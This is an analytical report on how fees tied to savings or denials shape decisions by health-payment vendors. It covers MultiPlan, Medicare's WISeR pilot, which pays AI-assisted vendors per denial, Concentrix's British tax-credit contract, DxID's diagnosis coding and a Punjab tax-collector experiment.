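MultiPlan's work affects the price of care rather than its approval. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. When a worker sees a doctor outside the insurer's network, there is no agreed price, so the insurer often asks MultiPlan what to pay. *Insurers reap hidden fees by slashing payments* (New York Times, 2024) reported that the insurer and MultiPlan often each charge the employer a percentage of the difference between the bill and the payment.

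The baseline is therefore the doctor's bill. The table shows the effect of this baseline, assuming that the two companies together charge 35 percent of the savings. For comparison, it uses an older method that federal judge Matthew Kennelly describes in *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (2025). Insurers used to estimate the usual local charge for a treatment and offer 80 to 90 percent of it. If the usual charge is $6,000, an 80 percent offer is $4,800.

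| | Doctor bills $10,000 | Doctor bills $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the doctor | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Savings under the contract | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| Fees at 35 percent | $2,450 | $5,950 |
| Total cost to the employer | $5,450 | $8,950 |
| Cost under the older method | $4,800 | $4,800 |

The employer pays $3,500 more for the second bill, although the treatment and the doctor's payment are the same. In both cases it would have paid less under the older method, even though its contract shows a saving of at least $7,000. The employer could pay less than under the older method if the percentage were lower or the usual charge were higher.

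MultiPlan doesn't set the doctor's bill, so it can't inflate this baseline by itself. But under its usual pricing method, a higher bill can raise its fee. According to Claritev's annual report, most clients that use its benchmark pricing choose a program called Data iSight, which bases its recommended payments on hospitals' costs and on the median payment to doctors. If a hospital raises its charges but its costs stay the same, the recommended payment should not rise, while the savings and the fee grow.

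The fee also rewards lower recommendations. If MultiPlan recommends $2,000 instead of $3,000 in the example, the fees rise by $350 and the employer still saves $650. Both the vendor and the employer gain at the expense of the doctor, or of the patient if the doctor bills for the rest. Claritev, like Performant, tells investors that such fees align its interests with its clients'.

### What the New York Times found

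Court records show that Cigna collected $4.47 million from employers for claims from eight addiction-treatment centres in California, while the centres received $2.56 million. Cigna collected about $1.75 for every dollar the centres received. MultiPlan received $1.22 million.

UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest insurer, earned about $1 billion a year from programmes of this kind, including its work with MultiPlan. That is roughly equal to MultiPlan's entire annual revenue. An insurer would normally have a reason to check the fees and work of a vendor it hires, but here the employer pays the fees and the insurer earns more when the vendor recommends a lower payment. The employers paying such fees include cities, counties and school districts, which the New York Times covered in a follow-up article, *How taxpayers are helping health insurers make even bigger profits* (2024).

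Former MultiPlan employees told the New York Times that their bonuses depended on the size of the reductions, and that the company's culture encouraged them to lock in unreasonably low payments. Some doctors received offers with deadlines only hours away and a warning that refusing could mean a lower payment. Company documents show that insurers could influence the recommendations, which MultiPlan marketed as independent. For example, an insurer can cap Data iSight's recommendations at a certain percentage of the claim.

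The tools also affected providers whose bills weren't inflated. Kelsey Toney, who treats children with autism in rural Virginia, charges the state's Medicaid rate. An Aetna subsidiary used MultiPlan's calculations to decide that a fair payment was less than half that rate. Toney didn't bill the two affected families for the difference, but she won't take new patients with similar insurance.

Other patients did get a bill. Gail Lawson had surgery for an infected wound after a heart operation, and UnitedHealthcare told her it would pay the surgeon $5,449.27, which left her owing more than $100,000. Kennelly writes that when MultiPlan negotiates a price, the doctor must agree not to bill the patient for the rest. Patients don't have this protection when the insurer pays a low amount without a deal.

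MultiPlan and the insurers told the New York Times that they are fighting rampant overbilling. Cigna said some doctors and hospitals had tried to charge up to 19 times what they charge Medicare. UnitedHealthcare said the fee is standard in the industry and that employers negotiate and accept it. It blamed "egregious" charges for the large bills and suggested that a medical staffing company suing it had stirred up the criticism. Aetna said it offers employers ways to reduce the risk of unexpected charges.

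Overbilling is a problem, and an employer that paid every bill in full would probably spend far more than it does with MultiPlan. That justifies limiting what doctors can charge, but not basing the vendor's fee on their bills.

Cigna also said that its fee has no influence on payments to providers, that clients know about it, and that it collects nothing if the doctor bills the patient for the balance. Losing the fee in that case works like a clawback and gives Cigna a reason to make offers that doctors will accept, but those offers can still be low. Suppose that 95 percent of doctors accept $3,000 on a $10,000 bill and 98 percent would accept $4,000. With a fee of 35 percent of savings, the lower offer earns an average of about $2,330 per bill and the higher one about $2,060. The lower offer is more profitable unless its acceptance rate falls below 84 percent. Doctors suing MultiPlan allege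 that providers accept its first offer more than 95 percent of the time. Kennelly finds this plausible because a doctor will often prefer a guaranteed partial payment from an insurer to the possibility of collecting the full amount from a patient.

### The lawsuits

Within days of the investigation, the American Hospital Association urged the US Labor Department to look into MultiPlan and the insurers. In May 2024, Senators Wyden and Sanders asked MultiPlan whether its contracts disclaim the legal duty to act in the interest of the health plans it serves.

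In the main court case, doctors and hospitals accuse MultiPlan and insurers of working together to hold down payments by using the same pricing service. In June 2025 Judge Kennelly refused to dismiss the antitrust and consumer protection claims but dismissed the unjust enrichment claims. At this stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he found the case legally plausible but did not decide whether price-fixing happened. MultiPlan, now called Claritev, denies the accusation. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the company says it relies on publicly accessible data instead of competitors' private information.

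*New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) reports that HealthLGX, which holds claims from many doctors' practices, filed a related suit in July 2026. The suit alleges that MultiPlan's low payments also pulled down the figures in FAIR Health, an independent database that other insurers use to set rates. If that is true, MultiPlan's recommendations have reduced payments even from insurers that never hired it, and have distorted a database that buyers might otherwise use as a fairer baseline.

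Employers have also begun to sue. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four others filed a case against UnitedHealth in 2026, as Emerson reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (2026). They allege that it charged their plans undisclosed fees and improperly approved claims. The second allegation illustrates that a company spending an employer's money can overpay claims as well as underpay them.

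The main trial is due in December 2027, according to *About the MultiPlan Price-Fixing Proposed Class Action* by Edelson, a law firm for the doctors. A verdict may not settle whether the percentage fee distorts MultiPlan's recommendations, because insurers could illegally coordinate prices through a vendor paid a flat fee, and even without coordination, a vendor paid from savings could recommend payments that are too low. The internal documents that both sides are now exchanging could be more useful, especially if they show how recommendations changed when a client's fee terms changed.

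## What has Medicare's programme of paying technology companies per denial shown so far?

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a six-year test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which technology companies use AI to help review treatment requests and earn a fee when they refuse one. CMS publishes the fee formula, and a lawsuit by EFF has forced it to release internal records. Outsiders therefore know much more about WISeR's contracts than about EviCore's or MultiPlan's, but they still know little about how often WISeR's decisions are right.

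### How the programme works

CMS picked six states and assigned one company to each. Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, providers could submit requests from 5 January for treatment on or after 15 January.

EFF counts 13 services in WISeR's first year, including steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The programme also applies to skin substitutes in some states. CMS chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, and left out emergency care and anything that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown's health insurance research centre CHIR, reports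 that in April 2026 CMS postponed including two services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal decompression procedure, to allow more time to prepare. KFF expects WISeR's overall impact to be modest because it involves so few services and states.

A doctor can operate without first asking the vendor for approval, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The doctor has 45 days to supply the medical record for that review. If the doctor does ask first and the vendor refuses, Medicare will deny any later claim for the operation. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a licensed clinician must review every denial.

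### What one denial is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the fee for a refused request:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the percentage of 2025 claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in that state refused as medically unnecessary. CMS subtracts it because Medicare was already making those savings before WISeR. The quality multiplier depends on the vendor's score for accuracy, speed and other measures.

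Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 5 percent. That leaves $3,800, and a quarter of it is $950. The quality score then changes the fee as follows:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100% | $950.00 |
| 60 to 84 | 95% | $902.50 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $855.00 |

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. When it reviews a bill after treatment, CMS uses almost the same formula, but with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim instead of a regional average.

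Some press reports give percentages other than 25. CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, shortly before the launch, so some of those figures may describe older terms. The guide's figure is the one to rely on, unless the signed contracts differ.

CMS says it will financially penalise vendors for inappropriate denials, but the penalty from its quality multiplier is small. In the example, a vendor with a top score earns $950,000 from 1,000 paid denials. With the worst possible score, it would earn $950,760 from 1,112 paid denials, so 11.2 percent more denials would more than offset the penalty. If each denial costs the vendor $300 more to process than an approval, it would need about 17 percent more denials to offset the penalty.

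The three bands also weaken the incentive to be accurate. A vendor loses nothing if its score falls from 100 to 85, and it loses no more of its fee at 30 than at 59. Medicare's recovery auditors, by contrast, lose a little of their bonus for each point their accuracy falls between 100 and 95 percent. WISeR's score also combines several measures, so a vendor could partly offset poor accuracy with quick answers, depending on how CMS weights the measures.

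The benchmark probably overstates what Medicare saves, because it counts each refused request as saving the full cost of a visit, less the discount. If the patient in the example gets $1,500 of other treatment instead, Medicare saves $2,500, but the vendor still earns $950, or 38 percent of the real saving. However, Medicare keeps all the savings from deterrence, because it pays the vendor nothing for them.

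### What discourages wrongful denials

The strongest protection in the contract is probably the doctor's right to resubmit a denied request any number of times at the vendor's expense. With each resubmission, the doctor can ask to discuss the request with a clinician who knows the specialty. If the vendor approves a request resubmitted within 120 days of the first decision, it loses the fee for the original denial.

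A vendor that wrongly refuses a request may therefore do a lot of unpaid work. With a $950 fee and $300 of extra costs, wrongful denials are profitable only if more than 32 percent of them survive resubmission and appeal. For a service with a $1,000 benchmark, the fee is $237.50, so the vendor loses money even on a correct denial.

CMS says that a vendor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. But according to the guide, after 120 days CMS treats another request for the same patient, doctor and service as new when it calculates fees. A vendor that refuses a request in January and again in June can apparently earn two fees. If it approves the June request instead, it keeps the January fee, even though the patient got the treatment and Medicare paid for it.

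This deadline matters most for a doctor's office that responds slowly or has to wait weeks for an answer to its first resubmission. The vendor can also earn a fee for refusing a request because of technical errors or missing documents, as long as the request contained the basic details that CMS needs to calculate the fee. The vendor loses that fee if the office sends the missing documents in time and wins approval, but keeps it if nobody follows up.

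The clawback on appeal is a weaker protection, because a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment, and must first give the patient formal notice that Medicare isn't expected to pay. Few doctors are likely to implant an expensive device knowing this, and a patient who never gets the treatment can't appeal. The clawback is probably more useful when the vendor reviews a bill after treatment, because the doctor has already done the work and wants to be paid.

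CMS can also audit decisions, demand a correction plan, withhold payments or remove a vendor from the programme. The threat of removal is fairly credible because, according to EFF's list of released records, 66 companies applied for the six places. But a replacement would need months to connect its systems to Medicare's, and CMS might keep a mediocre vendor to avoid that disruption.

CMS calculates vendors' final fees for each quarter at least 120 days after the quarter ends, so it couldn't settle the first quarter of 2026 before late July. It may pay half of the expected amount earlier. CMS calculates this advance without the quality score and includes denials that doctors can still get reversed, but it subtracts the advance from the final payment.

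### An exemption that can cost the vendor money

Doctors and suppliers with a good record can earn an exemption from review. Under CMS's guide, they must submit at least ten requests during an assessment period of up to a year and have at least 90 percent of them approved. A vendor can lower the 90 percent threshold but not raise it. The exemption lasts for at least a year, during which the vendor may ask for no more than ten records to check that the provider still follows the rules. The first exemptions were due to begin in July 2026.

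Exempting careful doctors from review should spare them a lot of paperwork, but it also removes requests that the vendor could have earned money by refusing. Suppose a clinic sends 200 requests a year and the vendor approves 184 of them, or 92 percent. The vendor denies the other 16, and if those denials stand, it earns $950 for each, or $15,200 in total. If reviewing all 200 costs $10,000, exempting the clinic costs the vendor $5,200 a year in profit.

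The vendor could avoid this by refusing five more requests, which would lower the approval rate to 89.5 percent and disqualify the clinic from exemption. It would also earn $4,750 if those five denials stood. For cheaper services, the vendor has a reason to be generous. At $237.50 per denial, the 16 refusals bring in only $3,800, so exempting the clinic saves the vendor $6,200.

There is no public evidence that a vendor has refused requests in order to keep a clinic below 90 percent. CMS could look for this by checking whether an unusual number of providers finish just under 90 percent, especially those who mostly request expensive services.

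### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the vendors, their software and any tests of its accuracy. It published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 additional pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

According to a status report dated 30 March, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. By comparison, traditional Medicare refused 22.9 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024, though mostly for different services. EFF's figure doesn't show how many of the patients refused later got approval, and one patient could account for several refusals if their doctor resubmitted the request.

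The records also describe long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. In March, doctors' offices in Ohio complained that they couldn't get answers from Innovaccer, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number it needed. Another office described patients crying in pain while they waited for a procedure to repair spinal fractures. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a June 2026 report by Tahir for KFF Health News, found similar frustration among doctors and patients, who called the trial "horrendous".

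CMS had noticed many of these problems within weeks. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article from November, describes the letters it sent to four of the six vendors and the replies that EFF obtained:

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On 6 February, 459 requests were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
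| Innovaccer, Ohio | On 20 February, its online portal still wasn't working, despite a month's extension | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | On 27 February, CMS said it had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined about a month late, that the faults were technical and that it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix, Washington | On 17 March, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

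CMS warned Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed its new deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's early September note to clients, reports that CMS had also ordered Virtix to submit a correction plan because it had missed the 72-hour deadline.

The fullest account of the effect on patients also comes from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from the state, published the results. The sample is small, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses their claims, but their answers fit CMS's own finding that Virtix was too slow.

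### Launch failures or effects of the fee?

A rushed start seems to have caused most of the delays. CMS launched WISeR about six months after announcing it. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically, which a vendor trying to maximise its fees wouldn't choose to do. Innovaccer blamed changing requirements, unclear decision-making and a lack of time to test the whole process with doctors.

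The Ohio complaints also came from doctors dealing with that company, so something other than a strict refusal policy was probably delaying their requests. The process depends on several computer systems. For example, when a doctor sends a request directly to a vendor, the regional Medicare contractor has to create the tracking number, which can take 24 to 36 hours even when everything works.

Paying per denial may have made the delays worse, even though a vendor doesn't directly profit from leaving requests unanswered. It earns a fee only when it issues a denial, so a prompt approval brings in no money. A vendor with a queue of requests that it expects to approve therefore has little reason to hire more nurses, apart from its quality score and the risk of angering CMS. A flat fee per request would pay it for clearing the queue.

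The high denial rate at Virtix is better evidence that the fee has an effect, but it has other possible explanations. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so an accurate reviewer might refuse many requests. Doctors' offices were also new to the process and may have left out documents. All six vendors work under the same formula and 25 percent rate, so the rate alone can't explain why one refuses more than another. The states may differ in their doctors, services and prices, and some vendors may respond more strongly to the fee.

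Of CMS's four letters, only the one of 17 March questioned a vendor's pattern of denials. It went to Virtix, which was refusing more than half of its requests, but the correction plan that CMS later demanded from the company concerned speed. CMS may have looked into the denials and found them sound, or it may have acted on the missed deadlines because they are much easier to prove. The letters don't show which explanation is right, and Hanson notes that they also don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

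A few comparisons would help to separate the fee from everything else:

- If the fee drives denials, vendors should refuse expensive services more often than cheap ones with equally strong medical evidence.
- A high approval rate on resubmission, with no new documents, would suggest that many first refusals were wrong.
- Medicare's regional contractors, which are reimbursed for their costs, already handle prior authorization for some implanted spinal stimulators. CMS could compare their decisions with those of WISeR's vendors on similar patients.

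Even then, the software would be hard to judge. EFF has published much more about the contracts than about the AI, and says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. The public records don't show how long clinicians spend on each denial or how often they overrule the software.

In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, a commentary for AcademyHealth, Yaver (2026) concludes that the programme delayed necessary care in its first seven months without reducing waste. The evidence for delays is strong. The claim about waste is harder to support, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much unnecessary treatment WISeR has prevented. Some of those 20,000 refusals may have spared patients an injection or implant that would not have helped them.

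### The fight in Congress

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The health department argued that its announcement was only guidance. In May, GAO rejected that argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) and concluded that the announcement was a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it takes effect.

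GAO found that the announcement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's regional contractors to the vendors, since the contractors must follow the vendors' decisions. It also reasoned that new technology and a fee based on lower spending could change which claims Medicare pays. Medicare's recovery auditors also earn a share of savings, but GAO pointed out that they review only claims Medicare has already paid.

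The health department had also described participation as voluntary. GAO replied that it was voluntary for the technology companies but largely not for doctors, who can only choose whether the vendor reviews their work before or after treatment. GAO's decision was about procedure, and it didn't find that the vendors were making bad decisions. It said the effect on coverage was still unclear and acknowledged safeguards such as review by a clinician.

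GAO's finding let opponents use a special procedure for repealing rules. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal resolution from Senator Ron Wyden. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

Opposition to WISeR extends beyond Democrats. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. In *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, Olsen (2026) describes the vote as another sign of lawmakers' concern about delayed care. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running until at least 11 December.

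As of 8 December 2026, Congress hadn't settled what would happen after that deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend temporary funding until 19 March 2027. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), the bill provides full-year funding only for Congress's own operations, military construction and veterans' programmes, and leaves the remaining spending bills for later.

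The bill also contains a package of health measures. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers*, list the main ones, including higher Medicare payments for doctors and a delay in cuts to laboratory fees, but don't mention WISeR. If Congress passes the extension without adding a ban, the programme will probably continue into the spring. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, which improves the chances of another attempt to stop it. The president could still veto a repeal.

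The programme could affect many more patients than it does now, because CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. EFF obtained a planning document from June 2025 that lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Some of these would need urgent decisions, so delays like those in the first months could do much more harm.

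## What happens when other decisions are paid by result?

WISeR is less than a year old and private insurers' contracts are mostly secret, so some of the best evidence on pay by result comes from outside claim review. A British contract paid a firm a share of the savings from correcting benefit claims, much as Medicare pays its recovery auditors. An American firm had the opposite incentive, earning more when Medicare paid more. In Pakistan, researchers chose by lottery which tax collectors would earn a share of the revenue, which let them measure the effect of the pay itself.

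### Concentrix and British tax credits

Tax credits were a British benefit for low-income families. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, paid £28.2 billion in tax credits to about 4.4 million families in 2015–16. It estimated that 8.1 percent of tax credit spending in 2010–11 had gone on error and fraud, and in May 2014 it hired Concentrix, an outsourcing firm, to check more claims. The fullest account of the contract is *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

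HMRC's software picked out claims that looked risky. Concentrix then checked them against outside data, such as credit reference agency records. A joint bank account raised the risk rating of someone who had declared no partner, and so did unusually high childcare costs. Concentrix wrote to the claimants it selected, who had 30 days to send evidence. In the yearly renewals, claimants had to prove their claims were right, and Concentrix could cut or stop the payments of anyone who didn't reply. MPs and members of the public later complained that it had stopped payments because it wrongly believed claimants were living with people they had no connection to.

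Concentrix earned 3.9 percent of the savings, or 6.9 percent if the savings passed certain levels. HMRC counted both money recovered and future overpayments prevented, so part of the total was an estimate. The first contract also set minimum success rates. For example, Concentrix had to find error or fraud in at least 25 percent of the renewal cases about undeclared partners, with an average prevented loss of at least £7,350. At the 3.9 percent rate, a finding of that size earned Concentrix £287. In October 2015 HMRC dropped these minimums and raised the commission to 11 percent, which made the same finding worth £809.

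Concentrix was supposed to earn nothing from a decision that was later reversed. HMRC also checked a random sample of decisions each month and cut the commission in proportion to the errors, so 90 percent accuracy earned 90 percent of the commission. Unlike a clawback, this cut also covered mistakes that nobody had challenged, but it only removed the gain from them. If each finding was the same size, 100 decisions at 90 percent accuracy paid the same as 90 correct ones.

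### One in three decisions reversed

Concentrix wrote to 948,000 claimants and returned 181,000 of the cases to HMRC unfinished. Of the rest, 564,000, or about 74 percent, needed no change. The data matching had therefore led Concentrix to demand evidence from many families whose claims were correct, even though the company earned nothing from those cases and so had good reason to avoid them.

It cut or stopped payments in 108,000 cases. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 39 percent of these decisions, and 85 percent of the requests succeeded. Reconsideration reversed 32 percent of all decisions, while appeals reversed about 9 percent of denials in Medicare Advantage. The success rates were similar, at 85 percent in Britain and 81 percent in Medicare Advantage, so nearly all of the difference comes from the share of decisions that people challenged. Medicare patients who don't appeal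 might have weaker cases, but the British figures show that the success rate can stay high even when people challenge more than a third of decisions.

Some of these reversals came from new documents, but others probably came from documents that claimants had already sent and nobody had read. By the end of August 2016, Concentrix had more than 129,000 cases in which it had received evidence but not dealt with it within 30 days.

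Concentrix also handled the reconsiderations itself. The Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on benefits, warned that this gave Concentrix staff a reason to uphold their own decisions. Roughly 70 percent of reconsiderations succeeded in 2015 and 86 percent in 2016, when HMRC staff took over some of the work. The rise may be due to the HMRC staff's independence or to the disorder of that summer, which probably led to more bad decisions.

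Concentrix's work looked much better in HMRC's accuracy checks than in the reconsiderations. The firm lost £2.8 million for missing the 97 percent accuracy target, roughly a tenth of the commission it would otherwise have earned, which suggests it scored around 90 percent. The checks tested whether Concentrix had followed HMRC's procedures and applied its guidance to the evidence it had, so a decision to stop payments to someone whose letter had been lost could count as accurate.

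### Was the pay to blame?

HMRC said its main reason for ending the contract was unanswered phone calls, rather than wrong decisions. In mid-August 2016, HMRC's system automatically stopped payments to 45,508 families in Concentrix's caseload who hadn't renewed their claims, about twice as many as Concentrix had expected. Concentrix had forecast around 8,000 calls a week, but in the week of 15 August it received 48,000 and left 19,000 unanswered. Its call centre never had more than the equivalent of 146 full-time staff, against a planned peak of 189, and a software update had locked staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours.

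HMRC announced in September that it wouldn't extend Concentrix's contract, and the two sides ended it in November. MoneySavingExpert's *HMRC and Concentrix plunged tax credit claimants into 'humiliating hardship'* (2016) describes a parliamentary committee's report condemning both. Concentrix replied that the contract had been hugely complex.

Much of this looks like poor planning. Between May and July 2016 Concentrix closed an average of 6,200 cases a week, though it had planned to reach 30,000. It earned most of its money from finished cases, so the backlog reduced its own income.

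HMRC had seen similar problems under a fixed fee. In a 2013 pilot, a firm called Transactis got 70 percent of decisions right, and the company answering the phones missed about a third of the calls. Transactis recommended changing or ending 53 percent of the awards it investigated, compared with about 12 percent for Concentrix. The comparison is rough because the pilot covered different kinds of error, but it gives no sign that paying Concentrix a share of the savings made it harsher.

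Payment by results probably made the service worse. Concentrix earned nothing for answering a parent's call, and the penalties for poor service after October 2015 were capped at 10 percent of its commission and came to about 3 percent. Concentrix also had little money to spend on staff. Over the whole contract, it received about £34 for each case it opened and spent about £56. HMRC had chosen payment by results to move the financial risk to the contractor, and when the savings fell short, Concentrix had less reason to hire anyone.

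The clawback also failed when the contract ended. To agree a quick exit, HMRC let Concentrix keep £6.9 million for decisions that were reversed on reconsideration, about a fifth of the £32.5 million it paid the firm in total.

HMRC had forecast savings of £1.03 billion. It saved an estimated £193 million, after subtracting the cost of moving its own staff onto Concentrix's cases. Concentrix lost £20.5 million. HMRC blamed the shortfall on a late start and the small number of cases Concentrix worked on, while Concentrix thought there was less error to find.

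HMRC still saved nearly £6 for every pound it paid. *HMRC blames Concentrix debacle for fraud-reduction problems* (Dunton, 2017) reports that HMRC expected to miss its next error target because it had lost the extra capacity. But the savings figure excludes the cost to families. Concentrix itself said that people whose payments it wrongly stopped went without them for six to eight weeks on average. HMRC decided not to hire another contractor.

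### DxID and diagnoses that raised Medicare's bill

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, based on the diagnoses the insurers report. Suppose a diagnosis of kidney disease raises the payment for one patient by $3,000 a year. A firm that finds the diagnosis for a 20 percent share of the increase earns $600, and the insurer keeps $2,400. The firm earns nothing for finding a diagnosis the insurer ought to delete. An auditor paid from Medicare's savings could read the same medical record and earn money only from the deletion.

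DxID, a subsidiary of the insurer Independent Health in Buffalo, New York, earned up to 20 percent of the extra revenue it produced. In 2021 the US government accused both companies and DxID's chief executive, Betsy Gaffney, of submitting false claims. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2021), DxID reread old medical records, often ones that had already been checked several times, and added conditions that no doctor had recorded as relevant to the patient's care that year.

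The complaint also accuses DxID of sending doctors forms that suggested extra diagnoses, up to a year after the patient's visit. Some suggestions allegedly came from an algorithm that predicted what the patient was likely to have. Gaffney allegedly wanted chronic kidney disease on most of the forms because "[p]retty much everyone over age 70 has some level of CKD". The forms led to more than 125,000 diagnosis codes, though some may have been correct.

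Doctors had to sign the forms, which should have prevented false diagnoses. The government alleges that DxID knew doctors were accepting its suggestions, often without any basis. Critics of AI review worry that busy reviewers will do the same.

No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Independent Health and DxID denied all of them in a 2021 statement to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. They settled in December 2024, and the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* states that it is not an admission of liability. The settlement payments could reach $100 million, but only $36.5 million is guaranteed, including $2 million from Gaffney. The rest depends on Independent Health's finances. The insurer also agreed to have an outside organisation check a sample of its patients' records every year for five years, according to the Department of Justice.

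Another client, Group Health Cooperative in Washington State, used DxID's record reviews but refused to help send the forms to doctors. This suggests that a buyer can restrain a vendor even while paying it a percentage. Kaiser, which now owns Group Health, paid $6.4 million in 2020 to settle similar allegations, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage insurer to pay up to $98M to settle false claims*. Teresa Ross, a Group Health employee, had brought the case in 2012, more than 12 years before the main settlement.

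Even if every allegation is true, the case doesn't show how much of the conduct was due to DxID's fee and how much to the insurer's own financial interest. Independent Health kept at least 80 percent of the extra money, so it would also have profited from doubtful diagnoses if it had paid DxID a flat fee. HealthFair, another company that supplied diagnoses to insurers, settled with the Department of Justice even though the insurers had paid it a fixed fee.

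Doctors' groups can have the same interest when their budget depends on how sick their patients appear. In August 2026 a Florida group, The Villages Health System, agreed to pay $541.5 million over invalid diagnosis codes. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) links that case and two others to the government's interest in risk-sharing pay. Such a risk contract can reward a vendor both for spending less on patients and for making them look sicker.

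The errors alleged against DxID all raised payments, and its fee rewarded higher payments. They were also harder to notice than Concentrix's mistakes. A family knows within weeks that its benefit has stopped, but Medicare, which paid for DxID's alleged errors, received only a diagnosis code.

### A lottery for tax collectors in Punjab

Governments from ancient Rome to royal France sold private "tax farmers" the right to collect taxes and keep part of the money. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested a milder version with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The province's property tax follows a formula based on the size, location and use of each property. A team of three officials applies the formula in each of 482 tax districts. Officials can undercharge an owner in return for a bribe, for example by recording a shop as a home.

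Lotteries assigned 218 of the districts to performance pay over two years. There were three versions:

- In the revenue scheme, teams received 20 to 40 percent of whatever they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many officials doubled their salaries.
- The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula, but added or subtracted about three-quarters of an official's basic salary depending on how the district ranked for accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction.
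- The flexible bonus scheme let senior officials rank the districts on a wider range of criteria, including their own judgment.

Independent surveyors measured about 12,000 properties and compared the results with the official tax records. They also asked owners how satisfied they were and what bribe someone with a similar property would normally pay. The table compares each scheme with ordinary salaries. Satisfaction and inaccuracy are scored from 0 to 1.

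| Scheme | Extra revenue in year two | Net return on the bonuses | Change in satisfaction | Change in inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14% | 35% to 51% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Revenue plus | 10% | 14% to 28% | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Flexible bonus | 6% | −14% to 0% | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Across all three schemes, revenue was about 10 percent higher than in the comparison districts, having grown by 41 percent over the two years instead of 28 percent. The gain from the flexible bonus wasn't statistically significant, and most of the changes in satisfaction and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

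In the second year, another 70 districts got the same progress reports and meetings as those in the revenue scheme, but no money. Their revenue didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and Khan and colleagues estimate that closer attention explains at most a third of the scheme's effect. The trial therefore tests the effect of the pay itself, which Shi's study of Medicare's auditors couldn't do.

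The extra money came from a small number of properties. Over two years, teams with performance pay added or revalued about 180 properties per district, compared with 97 elsewhere. Most of the increase came from properties supposedly new to the tax register, but more than half of these dated from before 2011. The inspectors had probably known about many of them and had not reported them.

The new valuations were also accurate. A typical property in the comparison districts was officially valued about a fifth below the surveyors' figure, while properties that inspectors had just revalued were, on average, neither overtaxed nor undertaxed. In a check of 22 districts, appeals were no more common where officials had performance pay.

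### Why bribes went up as well

For most owners, taxes stayed the same but bribes increased. The going rate they reported rose by 594 rupees (about $6), 32 percent more than in the comparison districts. Owners also said that bribes had become more frequent, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

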